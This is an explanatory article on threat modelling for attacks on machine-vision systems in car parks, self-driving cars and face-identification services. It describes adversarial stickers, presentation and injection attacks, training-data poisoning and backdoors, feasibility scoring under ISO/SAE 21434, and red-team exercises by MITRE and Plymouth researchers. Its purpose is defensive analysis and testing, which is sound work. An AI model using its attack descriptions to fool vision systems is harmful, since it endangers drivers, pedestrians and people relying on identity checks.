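# Threat modelling for attacks on deployed machine-vision systems, and how red-team findings change their design

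## What a threat model of a machine-vision system contains

Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to draw information from images, such as whose face is in front of a laptop or what speed a road sign allows. Machine-vision systems now make decisions that clerks or drivers used to make, and some people benefit when those decisions are wrong. In an example from the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the checks that American state unemployment offices relied on. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a face) or used pictures and recordings of somebody else to claim pandemic benefits. Two years later, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past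 ID.me's face check as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, by which routes, and which assumptions its safety depends on. The practice comes from software security. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce it to four questions, which ask what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. Even the first question takes some effort to answer for a vision system, because an image passes through a good deal of hardware and software before anything acts on it.

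### From the scene to the decision

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on the security of this path in self-driving cars. It divides the path into the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application that uses the data. A phone or a roadside camera has different hardware but much the same sequence.

A camera records whatever light reaches it, whether from a real pedestrian, a picture of one or a laser. Sun, shadow and rain alter that light before it reaches the electronics. The lens focuses the light onto the sensor. In cameras with adjustable focus the lens moves, and researchers have disturbed it with sound. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements behind a colour filter, and a circuit converts their output into numbers. Many sensors read the grid line by line (a rolling shutter), so a rapidly flickering light can leave stripes across the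 picture. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect to make a recogniser misclassify traffic signs without people at the roadside noticing.

The sensor sends its numbers over a cable, or over a network if the computer is somewhere else. A driver, the software through which a computer operates a device, receives them. An image signal processor rebuilds full colour, removes noise, and scales, crops or compresses the picture for the next stage. Because shrinking a picture discards information, an attacker can exploit scaling alone by preparing an image that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once it is shrunk.

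The model receives its input only at this point. It finds objects in the frame or assigns a label to one, and a tracker links the detections in successive frames so that the system can estimate where a vehicle is heading. A decision rule then converts the result into an action such as braking or unlocking. The application also sends signals back to the sensor to adjust its exposure and gain, so a disturbance in one picture can change how the camera takes the next.

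This path also depends on stored data: training images, the model's parameters, calibration settings, enrolled faces, and the updates that replace any of these. An attacker who gains access to this data may not need to touch the camera. In backdoor poisoning, as NIST describes it, an attacker adds training images that contain a particular pattern, and the trained model then makes errors when it encounters that pattern in use.

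A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence it. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from something the designer does not control to something that relies on that data. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from a group at the consortium that sets web standards, recommends drawing the data flow first and then adding the boundaries. Anyone who finds no boundary in the drawing should ask whether everything in it has the same privileges.

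A machine-vision system always has a trust boundary at the lens, which can't be closed because the camera has to accept light from strangers. It has another wherever training data and updates come in from outside. Whether the link between sensor and processor crosses a boundary depends on who holds the hardware. In a car, the cable runs inside the bodywork. Kühr and colleagues found only one study that injected manipulated images there, and they judged that the attacker would need several pieces of custom-built equipment, a group of experts and access to within ten centimetres. When a bank checks a customer's face over the internet, the camera, its driver and the operating system all belong to the person being checked. The boundary is then where the video enters the bank's server, and the same attack may need only software.

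### The parts of a threat model

An asset is anything the system has to protect. W3C counts anything of value to a stakeholder, including data, credentials, safety and reputation. The attacker's goal depends on the asset. NIST sorts goals into making the system produce wrong output, making it unavailable, and extracting private information from it. An attack that aims for wrong output is targeted if the attacker needs one specific error, such as passing a face check as a particular customer. Walking past a watch-list camera without setting it off is an untargeted attack, which is usually easier because any wrong answer will do.

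Access describes where the attacker can reach the system. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access to the scene or the sensor, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, model parameters or software. They avoid assuming that one attacker has all three.

A threat model also specifies how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker does not but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Keeping the internals secret gives limited protection. NIST notes that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the target can compute the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer, where an attack computed on one model succeeds against another.

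In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which requires designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A designer may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

The attacker's means are the actions available to them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, had mostly misjudged these means. Defence papers usually assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, and found no convincing example.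 Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop the picture because the viewers are complicit. Someone who steals a phone with face unlock can hold anything up to its camera. The little field evidence available supports their argument. NIST cites a study of 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

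Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker limited to small changes is a poor match for real threats. They defend testing against one anyway, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers, and their positions are compatible, because a model that passes a small-change test may still fail against realistic attacks.

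Assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the rest of the analysis to be true. W3C advises checking them and asking what threat appears if one fails. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the changes and that somebody has decided to accept. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on a security blog, shows both in a small classifier that recognises huskies. Its author accepts the risk that an intruder copies the model, because only an upload limit had prevented its publication. The same list treats the theft of users' uploaded pictures as dealt with, since the program holds them only briefly in memory. But it also includes a task for a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, which is to break in and check whether copies end up in a temporary folder.

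An attack's success rate means little until these parts are written down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. An 80% success rate for a backdoor that steers a model to a chosen output measures a different risk from an 80% success rate for a sticker that only degrades the model's performance.

### Attack and ordinary error

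Cameras also fail without anyone's help. Rain blurs the picture, or a lorry blocks the view. Gupta and Passerone treat weather, lighting and obstruction as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, and do not count them as attacks. The two call for different tests. To measure ordinary error, an engineer collects a representative sample of images and counts the mistakes. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the cost of a wrong one, the quantity of interest is the average

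$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

An attacker does not draw images from that sample. Given a starting image, the attacker looks for the version of it that does the most damage. Carlini and colleagues write the corresponding quantity, for someone who may alter the image by less than a distance $\epsilon$ on some measure $\mathcal{D}$, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

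The only difference is the maximum, which changes how the system has to be tested. A few hundred or a few thousand random images give a decent estimate of an average. Finding a maximum requires a search, and a search that finds no errors may have been too weak to find any. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concludes that a score against any fixed attack is informative only to the extent that the attack would have found errors if they existed.

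Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has a chance of $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, just under 0.1%, of finding even one failure, so the system looks perfect, and for ordinary use it nearly is. But an attacker who finds the one bad input can present it every time, which raises the failure rate for that attacker to close to 100%.

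### Three places to deceive a camera system

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something false, such as a printed face or a mask, in front of the real camera, and everything behind the lens works as intended. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts false images into the data path after the lens, either bypassing the real camera or replacing its output. A physical adversarial object is a real sticker, sign or garment with a pattern computed to make a vision model err. It is also placed in the scene, but it takes effect later, in the model. When the pattern covers a limited area of the image, researchers call it an adversarial patch.

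Defences tend to address one of these attacks and miss the others. For example, a liveness check tests whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a living person who is present. If it looks for traces of paper or glass, such as glare or a flat surface, it can find them in a presentation attack, but not in a clean recording of the genuine customer that is injected into the system, bypassing the camera. The designer might respond with a camera that signs every frame cryptographically, so that the server can reject pictures from elsewhere. That camera would still sign a picture of a rubber mask, because the signature confirms only that the frame came from the camera.

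Neither measure deals with the printed spectacle frames that NIST mentions as one of the earliest physical attacks on face recognition, because the wearer is alive, present, and in front of a genuine camera. The frames let the wearer evade detection or pass as another person. They could also be called a disguise and classed as a presentation attack, since the border is not sharp. They stand apart because a human guard would see a stranger in odd glasses. Gilmer and colleagues observe that where a guard is on duty, an attacker would do better with a good prosthetic that fools both the guard and the software.

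The research literature has the same gaps. Kühr and colleagues found that software defences mostly don't account for the earlier layers, and found no paper solely about defences in the scene or at the sensor. Some attacks, such as blinding the sensor with a laser or poisoning the training data, fall outside all three classes.

### A gate that reads number plates

In an invented example, a company car park has a barrier that opens when a camera reads the number plate of one of 300 listed staff vehicles. The camera stands by the lane and sends video over a network cable to a computer in the gatehouse. The computer finds the plate, reads it, and checks it against the list once three consecutive frames give the same reading. The assets are the property behind the barrier, the staff's ability to get to work, and the log of who arrived when. The designers plan for an attacker who is an outsider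 with a modest budget, wants to get a car in, and knows nothing about the software.

Suppose the plate reader gets one plate in a hundred wrong, and one wrong reading in ten thousand matches a plate on the list. A stranger who drives up at random then gets in once in a million tries. The company could reasonably accept that rate, but it does not apply to any row of the table below.

| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker needs | Assumption that fails | Design change | Residual risk |
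|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied plate (presentation attack, no machine learning) | Scene | Sight of a staff car and a matching plate | A plate is on the car it belongs to | Require a radio tag in the car as well | Stolen or borrowed tag |
| Plate with a computed pattern (physical adversarial object) | Scene, with its effect in the model | A similar plate reader to compute on, and transfer | The reader errs only by chance | A second reader of another design must agree | Pattern that fools both |
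| Recording of a staff car (injection attack) | Network cable | Access to the cable or its switch | The video is live and comes from the camera | The camera signs and time-stamps each frame | Tampering inside the camera |
| Extra plate on the list | Stored data | An administrator's password | Only administrators edit the list | A colleague approves each new entry | Two dishonest employees |
| Following a staff car through | Nowhere on the vision path | Patience | One opening admits one car | A sensor in the lane lowers the barrier sooner | Accepted; a guard reviews the video |

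The copied plate deserves the most attention. The camera takes a true picture and the model reads every character correctly, so an accuracy test would count the reading as correct even though it let an intruder in. A more robust model would not help. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that computing a subtle pattern to make a car misread a stop sign takes effort and expertise and may not work on the deployed system, while anybody can knock the sign over. The gate's security depends on the plate number being secret. The number fails badly by the test that Carlini and colleagues set for secrets, since every passer-by can read it and the owner cannot easily change it.

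Suppose the company then hires a red team, which copies a plate and drives in. The company adds the radio tag, and the team re-tests the changed system with the original attack and with variants aimed at the change. The copied plate alone now fails. The team then tries a tag from an unlocked car, and later sends a driver with a copied plate and no tag to tell the guard that the tag is broken. Without these variants, the company would learn very little from the re-test. Carlini and colleagues regard a test that uses only attacks designed without the defence in mind as "of very limited utility".

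If the guard lifts the barrier, the threat model gets a new row and an assumption about guards that nobody had written down. The company then changes the procedure, the team returns to test it, and the cycle of assumption, attack, design change, re-test and revised threat model repeats. Embrace The Red calls threats and mitigations "a moving target" for this reason. *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, makes updating the threat model one of the red team's duties. It also asks the team to find its own ways of measuring the danger to systems in use, because academic metrics do not always apply to them. For the gate, a useful measurement might be how often the guard lifts the barrier for a driver with a plausible story.

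## Listing and ranking the attacks on a car's vision system

Five rows were enough to list the attacks on the car-park gate, which has one camera, but a carmaker has more to list. In a comparison of commercial systems, Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, six radars and four lidar units (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) on Waymo's sixth-generation self-driving system. Tesla uses eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar. The same sticker on the same sign can therefore affect the two systems differently, so an analyst has to draw a diagram of the particular car's system before listing the attacks on it.

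Gupta and Passerone offer a reference architecture, a general diagram that an engineer can adapt to a specific vehicle. Its perception layer contains the sensors and their interfaces. The data-processing layer calibrates, synchronises and merges the measurements, and runs the models that find, classify and track objects. The motion-estimation layer turns the results into positions, speeds and a short planned path, which the car follows by steering, braking or accelerating. Security depends partly on when the car merges its sensor data. If it merges raw measurements or features early, a disturbance in one sensor affects the combined data. If it first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, it can compare the decisions, but it gains less from analysing all the data together.

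### Three surfaces and eight attacks

The assets in this threat model are the sensor inputs, stored data, models, outputs, and interfaces between components. To find attacks on them, Gupta and Passerone borrowed a list of sixteen attack points from biometric recognition, the field that identifies people by faces or fingerprints. They matched each point to the part of a car that does the corresponding job. Every point involved data, a model or an input, so they made these their three attack surfaces and assigned eight kinds of attack to them. The last column of the table gives the property that each attack directly harms: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the data or the result) or availability (the system works when needed).

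| Surface | Attack | What the attacker does | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning | Adds, deletes or alters training examples | Integrity |
| Data | Data exfiltration | Steals training data or other stored material | Confidentiality |
| Model | Model extraction | Copies the model, for example by querying it repeatedly | Confidentiality |
| Model | Logic corruption | Alters the model's parameters or structure | Integrity |
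| Model | Membership inference | Works out whether a given image was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| Model | Side-channel attack | Deduces the model's structure from timing, power use or emissions | Confidentiality |
| Input | Evasion | Changes what the sensors record so that the model errs | Integrity |
| Input | Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts or alters data between the sensors and the processing | Confidentiality and integrity |

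The front camera's images are one asset. They are an input from the perception layer, and the car relies on them to match the road. The biometric list includes fakes shown to the sensor, which for a car lead to evasion. Gupta and Passerone give several examples. One research group used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Another group designed reflective patches that take effect only in a car's headlights at night. The biometric list also includes signals replayed or altered behind the sensor, which lead to a man-in-the-middle attack on the connection between camera and computer. This one asset therefore produces two entries with different attackers, a person at the roadside and a person with access to the wiring or the software.

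Gupta and Passerone consider the input surface the most exposed in practice. A printed patch and a line of sight are enough to attack a camera, whereas poisoning the training data usually takes privileged access. They also note that one attack can make another more effective. Someone who has extracted a model's structure through a side channel can use it to make a better patch, so a single attacker may use attacks from several rows of the table.

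One gap in the method is that none of the eight attacks harms availability directly, although denial of service appears twice among the sixteen attack points that Gupta and Passerone started from. Kühr and colleagues reviewed several papers on blinding cameras with strong light. They put one of these attacks in their high-risk group because it takes only standard equipment, little skill and no knowledge of the system. An analyst who worked down the eight rows might record blinding as a form of evasion and look for a misread sign instead of a complete loss of the camera's view.

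Outputs and interfaces also get less attention, because Gupta and Passerone treat them as secondary assets and expect the three surfaces to cover them. If an intruder deletes a pedestrian from the list of detected objects on its way to the planning software, the attack fits none of the table's rows well, because the camera images are genuine and the model is untouched. The table also has no place for somebody who removes a stop sign. As with the copied number plate, the images are accurate and the model makes no mistake.

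### STRIDE on the camera link

Another way to list attacks is to check each component for the same six kinds of threat. These are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, whose initials spell STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the method, and Microsoft developed it under that name. Each threat violates a property that the component should have. The table applies the six threats to the cable that carries pictures from a car's front camera to its computer.

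| Threat | Property it violates | On the camera link |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Another device poses as the camera |
| Tampering | Integrity | A device on the cable alters the frames |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | After a crash, nobody can prove which frames the camera sent |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Somebody copies video of passers-by |
| Denial of service | Availability | Somebody cuts the cable or fills it with noise |
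| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A malformed frame makes the receiving software run an attacker's code |

The severed cable, which is missing from the eight rows, appears here immediately. So does the crash investigator's problem, which someone thinking only about fooling the model probably wouldn't raise.

Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* redefines the six properties for machine learning. For example, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. A camera link that delivers every frame on time but washes out the picture would pass an ordinary availability check and fail this one. Their definition of authorisation, which allows only authorised parties to present inputs to the model, is harder to apply on a road, where anyone may walk in front of a car. The analyst has to apply the property to the camera's cable and accept that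 it can't be enforced at the lens.

In STRIDE-AI, the analyst starts from the ways in which an asset can fail, chooses the properties that would prevent those failures, and lists the corresponding threats. Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures for an energy company. They chose authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation for its live input stream, so their analysis of the stream covers spoofing, tampering and repudiation. A carmaker who copied that profile for the camera link would miss a cut cable, because the profile leaves out availability. A late reading from a power station may not matter much, but a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 28 metres in a second. Choosing the properties is therefore a judgement about safety, which the analyst makes before listing any threats.

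### An attack tree for the same link

An attack tree begins with the attacker's goal. Below it the analyst writes the ways to reach that goal, and below each way the conditions it depends on. At some points any one branch is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) contains a tree for manipulating speed limits. A small tree for the camera link might look like this:

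- **Goal: the computer acts on false pictures** (any one branch is enough)
  - A device on the cable replaces the frames (needs all of these)
    - The attacker reaches the cable
    - The computer accepts the device's frames as the camera's
    - The device stays in place while the car drives
  - The camera itself sends false frames (needs both)
    - The attacker delivers altered software to the camera
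    - The camera accepts it
  - Software on the car's computer replaces the frames after they arrive (needs this)
    - The attacker can run code there

The tree helps the analyst judge a design change. If the camera signs each frame, the analyst can strike out the branch with the device on the cable, but the other two remain. A camera with altered software may sign false frames, and code on the computer can replace a frame after the signature check. Mauri and Damiani found the same kind of limit in their energy case. Devices at the power stations signed their readings, so an outsider could not slip invented readings into the training data. But the company attached the labels later, so the signatures could not stop someone from swapping them.

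A tree covers only the goals that somebody thought to put at the top. The person copying video of passers-by appears in the STRIDE table but not in this tree, because that person isn't trying to deceive the car. The table, however, doesn't show the sequence of steps in an attack, or that "tampering" involves three separate conditions. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) combines the methods, using STRIDE as a checklist for what could go wrong with each asset and then working out the paths by which an attacker could cause it.

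A carmaker can't tell from either method which attack to deal with first. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD for a quick ranking. In DREAD, an assessor scores each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the training stream averaged 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both rated "medium". They acknowledge that such scores are subjective and can be inconsistent, and that DREAD is no longer recommended as the only method.

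### Points for feasibility

The car industry has a more detailed scheme in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard on the cybersecurity of road vehicles that ISO/SAE (2021) wrote to help engineers keep up with new technology and "evolving attack methods". Under the standard, an analyst rates how bad the consequences of an attack would be and how feasible the attack is, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open and gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a high total means a difficult attack. Breier and Hou reproduce its values:

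| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

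An attack's feasibility is high if its total is 0 to 13, medium if it is 14 to 19, low if it is 20 to 24, and very low if it is 25 or more. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

Other sources mostly agree with these numbers. Kühr and colleagues print the same points for expertise, window of opportunity and equipment, and the same four bands. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also starts "very low" at 25. For elapsed time, however, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points for up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17, a difference larger than the width of the medium band. The 10-point figure comes from a scale that the paper attributes to ISO/IEC 18045, the general IT security evaluation method from which the car standard took its approach.

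The analyst rates impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, finance, operation and privacy. On the safety scale that Kühr and colleagues reproduce, severe means life-threatening or fatal injuries. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 2 at very low feasibility, then 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises. For a major impact, each value is one lower.

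### A sticker and a cable

A hypothetical driverless car relies on its front camera to stop at junctions. One attacker puts a sticker with a computed pattern on a stop sign so that the car drives through without stopping. Another fits a device to the camera cable of someone else's parked car, which would let the attacker send the car's computer any image. Either attack could kill someone, so both have a severe impact.

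For the sticker, we assume that the attacker computes the pattern on a publicly available model and that it also works on the car. This takes an expert up to a month with an ordinary computer and printer, and the sign stands in a public street. For the cable, we assume that nobody has carried out the attack before. An expert needs up to six months, some restricted technical information and a purpose-built device, and has little time alone with the car. In the columns headed "changed", we revise one assumption for each attack.

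| Factor | Sticker | Sticker, changed | Cable | Cable, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 22 | 43 | 18 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | Very low | Medium |
| Risk (severe impact) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Under the original assumptions, the sticker ranks far higher, with a risk of 5 against 2. If patterns computed on public models do not transfer, however, the attacker needs the carmaker's own model, which is closely guarded. That changes one factor from 0 to 11 points and lowers the sticker's risk to 3. The carmaker can test whether the patterns transfer, and researchers have tried altered signs on cars that are on sale.

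Suppose somebody publishes a working method for the cable attack. A merely proficient follower might need a week, could learn everything necessary from the publication, and could buy the equipment. The stranger's access to the car is as poor as before, but the total drops from 43 to 18. The risk becomes 4, which ranks the cable above the sticker that fails to transfer, even though no part of the car has changed.

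Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in published attacks on car electronics. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a component while it checks whether its software is genuine. They counted 27 points for the first attacker, who had unlimited access to a unit. For someone repeating the attack, they counted 11 points if that person owns the car, 15 for a workshop employee and 21 for a stranger. The same attack on the same unprotected component therefore received all four ratings, depending on what was already known and who was attacking. They cite an industry study that also found inconsistent ratings, and found that analysts understand one factor in particular, the window of opportunity, very differently.

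The scale adds to the problem, because elapsed time jumps from 4 points for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. If the first sticker attacker needed two months instead of one, the total would rise from 11 to 24, and feasibility would drop from high to low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points instead of 17, which would make the total 17 and feasibility medium. The same attacker and sign would therefore have a risk of 3 on the first scale and 4 on the second.

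Kühr and colleagues scored real versions of both attacks from the research literature. For stickers on a stop sign, they counted 11 points for white-box knowledge, 8 for several experts and 1 for a range under ten metres. The total of 20 meant low feasibility and a risk of 2. Had the attack worked without knowledge of the model, the total would have been 9 and the risk 4. For false images injected into the connection behind the camera, expertise, access and equipment alone came to 27, and the risk was 1. These totals are not directly comparable with those in the table because Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time and used the attacker's distance from the car as the window of opportunity. The distance rule gives odd results for software attacks, since a remote attacker gets 10 points, as many as someone who has to hold a device within ten centimetres of the camera.

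The standard's two other examples are less laborious but can hide more. In the simplest, the analyst looks only at where the attack comes from, and any attack that requires physical access has very low feasibility. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, which multiplies four numbers for the attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction:

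$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U.$$

For physical access, $V$ is 0.20. Breier and Hou calculate that $E$ then cannot exceed 0.91, even with the other three values at their maximum, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. The cable attack is therefore rated very low whether or not anyone has published a method or the carmaker has protected the link. The sticker attack has no obvious place in either scheme, because the attacker touches a sign but not the car.

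Breier and Hou therefore require evidence for rating a hardware attack as very low, because that rating implies that the hardware resists the attack. Until the evidence exists, their analyst gives the component no credit for resistance and scores the attack as a follower would experience it. For the most serious cases, they accept only test results from hardware and software representative of what the carmaker sells. They give no credit for a supplier's description of its protective measures, since it shows that protection exists but not how strong it is.

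### What UN Regulation 155 requires

For many carmakers this analysis is a legal duty. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and assess the vehicle's risks to get type approval, the official permission to put a model on the market. It must also consider the threats in the regulation's Annex 5, which, according to Breier and Hou, include the extraction of cryptographic keys, connections left over from development, and manipulation of electronic hardware. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss the cable attack just because it requires physical access, even though two of the standard's three example methods would put it in the lowest band.

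After the sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond to them, and check that its protective measures still work. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The change in the cable's score shows why a single analysis before launch would not be enough. Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when the design or the likely attackers change, when the car acquires a new secret or security decision to protect, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. By that rule, the analyst should revisit the ratings when somebody finds a new way to deceive cameras with light.

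### Research attacks and real attackers

Even a careful ranking may direct money to the wrong place. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given research attacks low priority. A white-box attacker computes gradients to find which changes to an image will mislead the model most. The earlier example of phishing pages, whose makers computed no gradients, comes from this paper. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to specify their threat models precisely and to include what an attack costs the attacker.

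Research on car electronics gives their view some support. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks and found that seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. Researchers often used these mechanisms even though they have a reason to prefer ingenious methods.

Breier and Hou also give a test for when a simple attack makes a sophisticated one irrelevant. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Removing the stop sign takes a layman less than a day with ordinary tools, for a total of 1 point against the sticker's 11, and it is no harder on any single factor. If the damage is that a car drives through the junction, removal dominates the sticker, and a more robust sign classifier would not lower the risk. Removal does not dominate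 a sticker that makes a 30 sign read as 80, because a missing sign does not give the car a false limit. The sticker is easier than the cable attack but does not dominate it, because someone who controls the cable can make any object appear or vanish on any road.

The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it looks when attacks are rare and the harm is great. Suppose a carmaker monitors a million cars for a year and finds no sticker attack. If each car independently has a probability $p$ of being attacked that year, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ below about three in a million. At that upper rate, a fleet of 100 million cars would suffer about 300 attacks a year. This assumes that the carmaker would recognise every attack, but if someone peels the sticker off afterwards, the car's records may show only an ordinary misreading.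 If investigators recognise only one attack in ten, the figure rises to about 3,000.

Phishing is also a poor guide to attacks on cars, because phishers try constantly, earn money from each success and leave copies of their work that analysts can collect, while someone who wants to cause a crash may try only once. Past incidents are little help in predicting attacks after a method becomes public, when the time an attack takes may fall from months to days.

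Still, the same reasoning would justify defending against any attack that nobody has ever seen, and no carmaker can pay for that. The lack of known sticker attacks is a poor reason to lower their rating, but it doesn't make them more urgent than missing signs. Kühr and colleagues mention earlier work that combined signs seen by a camera with signs stored in a digital map, and they found that researchers had hardly explored the security benefits of doing so. A map that records a stop sign at the junction would help against both theft and stickers. It would not help with a temporary sign that road workers had put up that morning.

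## How red teams tested a face-identification service and an autonomous vessel

The rating of the sticker attack depended on whether a pattern computed on a public model would also fool the carmaker's model. A red team can test this by printing a pattern and trying it, while an analyst can only guess. Around 2020 a team at MITRE ran this kind of test on a commercial face-identification service. In 2023 researchers at the University of Plymouth published the results of several attacks on the vision software of a Royal Navy test boat.

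### A printed pattern and a chosen name

A face-identification service compares a face with those of enrolled people and returns the name of the closest match. MITRE tested one such service and recorded the exercise as case AML.CS0012 in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The team wanted the service to return the name of a particular wrong person.

The record has ten steps, beginning with the team gathering information about the model. The team then used a valid account to reach the interface to which customers' programs send their pictures. MITRE classes finding an account and working through such an interface as traditional techniques, the kind intruders use on any network. MITRE doesn't say whether the team opened the account as a customer or used someone else's. This matters to a designer because, if any customer can open an account, an attacker doesn't need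 to break in.

In the machine-learning part of the test, the team first queried the model to find out which people it could name, so that it could choose one of them. The team then collected similar public data and trained a substitute model on it. Face-recognition models typically turn a picture into a list of numbers and look for the enrolled person whose numbers are closest, so an attacker's pattern has to move the numbers towards those of the chosen person. The team computed its pattern on the substitute, using many simulated views so that the pattern would still work from another angle or in different light. The attack was therefore white-box against the substitute and black-box against the service, and its success depended on the pattern transferring from one to the other.

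Finally, the team printed the pattern and placed it in the scene, and the service made the error the team had planned. The camera had recorded the scene accurately, and nobody had altered the service's software. The attack disproved the assumption, which designers may never write down, that such a service confuses two people only by chance, so nobody can choose whom to be mistaken for.

In another exercise in the catalogue, Microsoft's red team stole a model and its training data from an internal service. It used the stolen model to compute its attack, then tested the results on the live system before carrying the attack out. MITRE's team had no stolen model, and its record mentions no such test. If the first print worked, the attack is easy. If the team needed fifty, an attacker would have to stand in front of the camera many times, and a guard might notice.

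Ordinary security failures can also give an attacker a better starting point than a substitute model. At the face-recognition company Clearview AI, a misconfigured code repository let an outside researcher register an account. He found production credentials there and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples.

### Agreeing on the scope

For the Plymouth exercise, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) gives a fuller description of how a red team works. Its checklist, RED-AI, has five parts: scope, information gathering and threat modelling, evaluation, reporting and mitigation, and validation and re-testing.

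The red team and the system's owner set the scope by deciding whether the test covers the whole life of the model or only the finished product, and what is off limits. The team needs permission for everything it does, including physical access, and a person to call if something goes wrong. Both sides agree on dates, who may see confidential material, and how the team will disclose any weakness. They also decide whether the team will attack the live system, a simulator or a physical copy.

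Walter and colleagues did not want a large, heavy vessel acting on a sabotaged model's output in a busy port. For safety, they installed the same software on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, for the dangerous tests, and kept the throttle under manual control throughout. This made the tests somewhat less realistic, since a small boat probably carries its camera lower and rolls more in the waves.

Scope also limits what a red team can find. The boat exercise did not include a full conventional security test, but the team recommended adding one because an intruder on the boat's internal network might be able to manipulate the model's input.

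### A boat that steers itself when the link drops

Bauza is an uncrewed vessel that carries sensors for anti-submarine work. An operator ashore controls it over a satellite link, which sometimes fails for long periods. If the boat stopped whenever the link failed, it would drift with the tide and wind, so a dropout protection module takes over instead. The module runs YOLOv8, a widely used open-source object detector, on images from a front camera. The boat continues its mission unless the detector finds any object, in which case it stops and waits for the operator.

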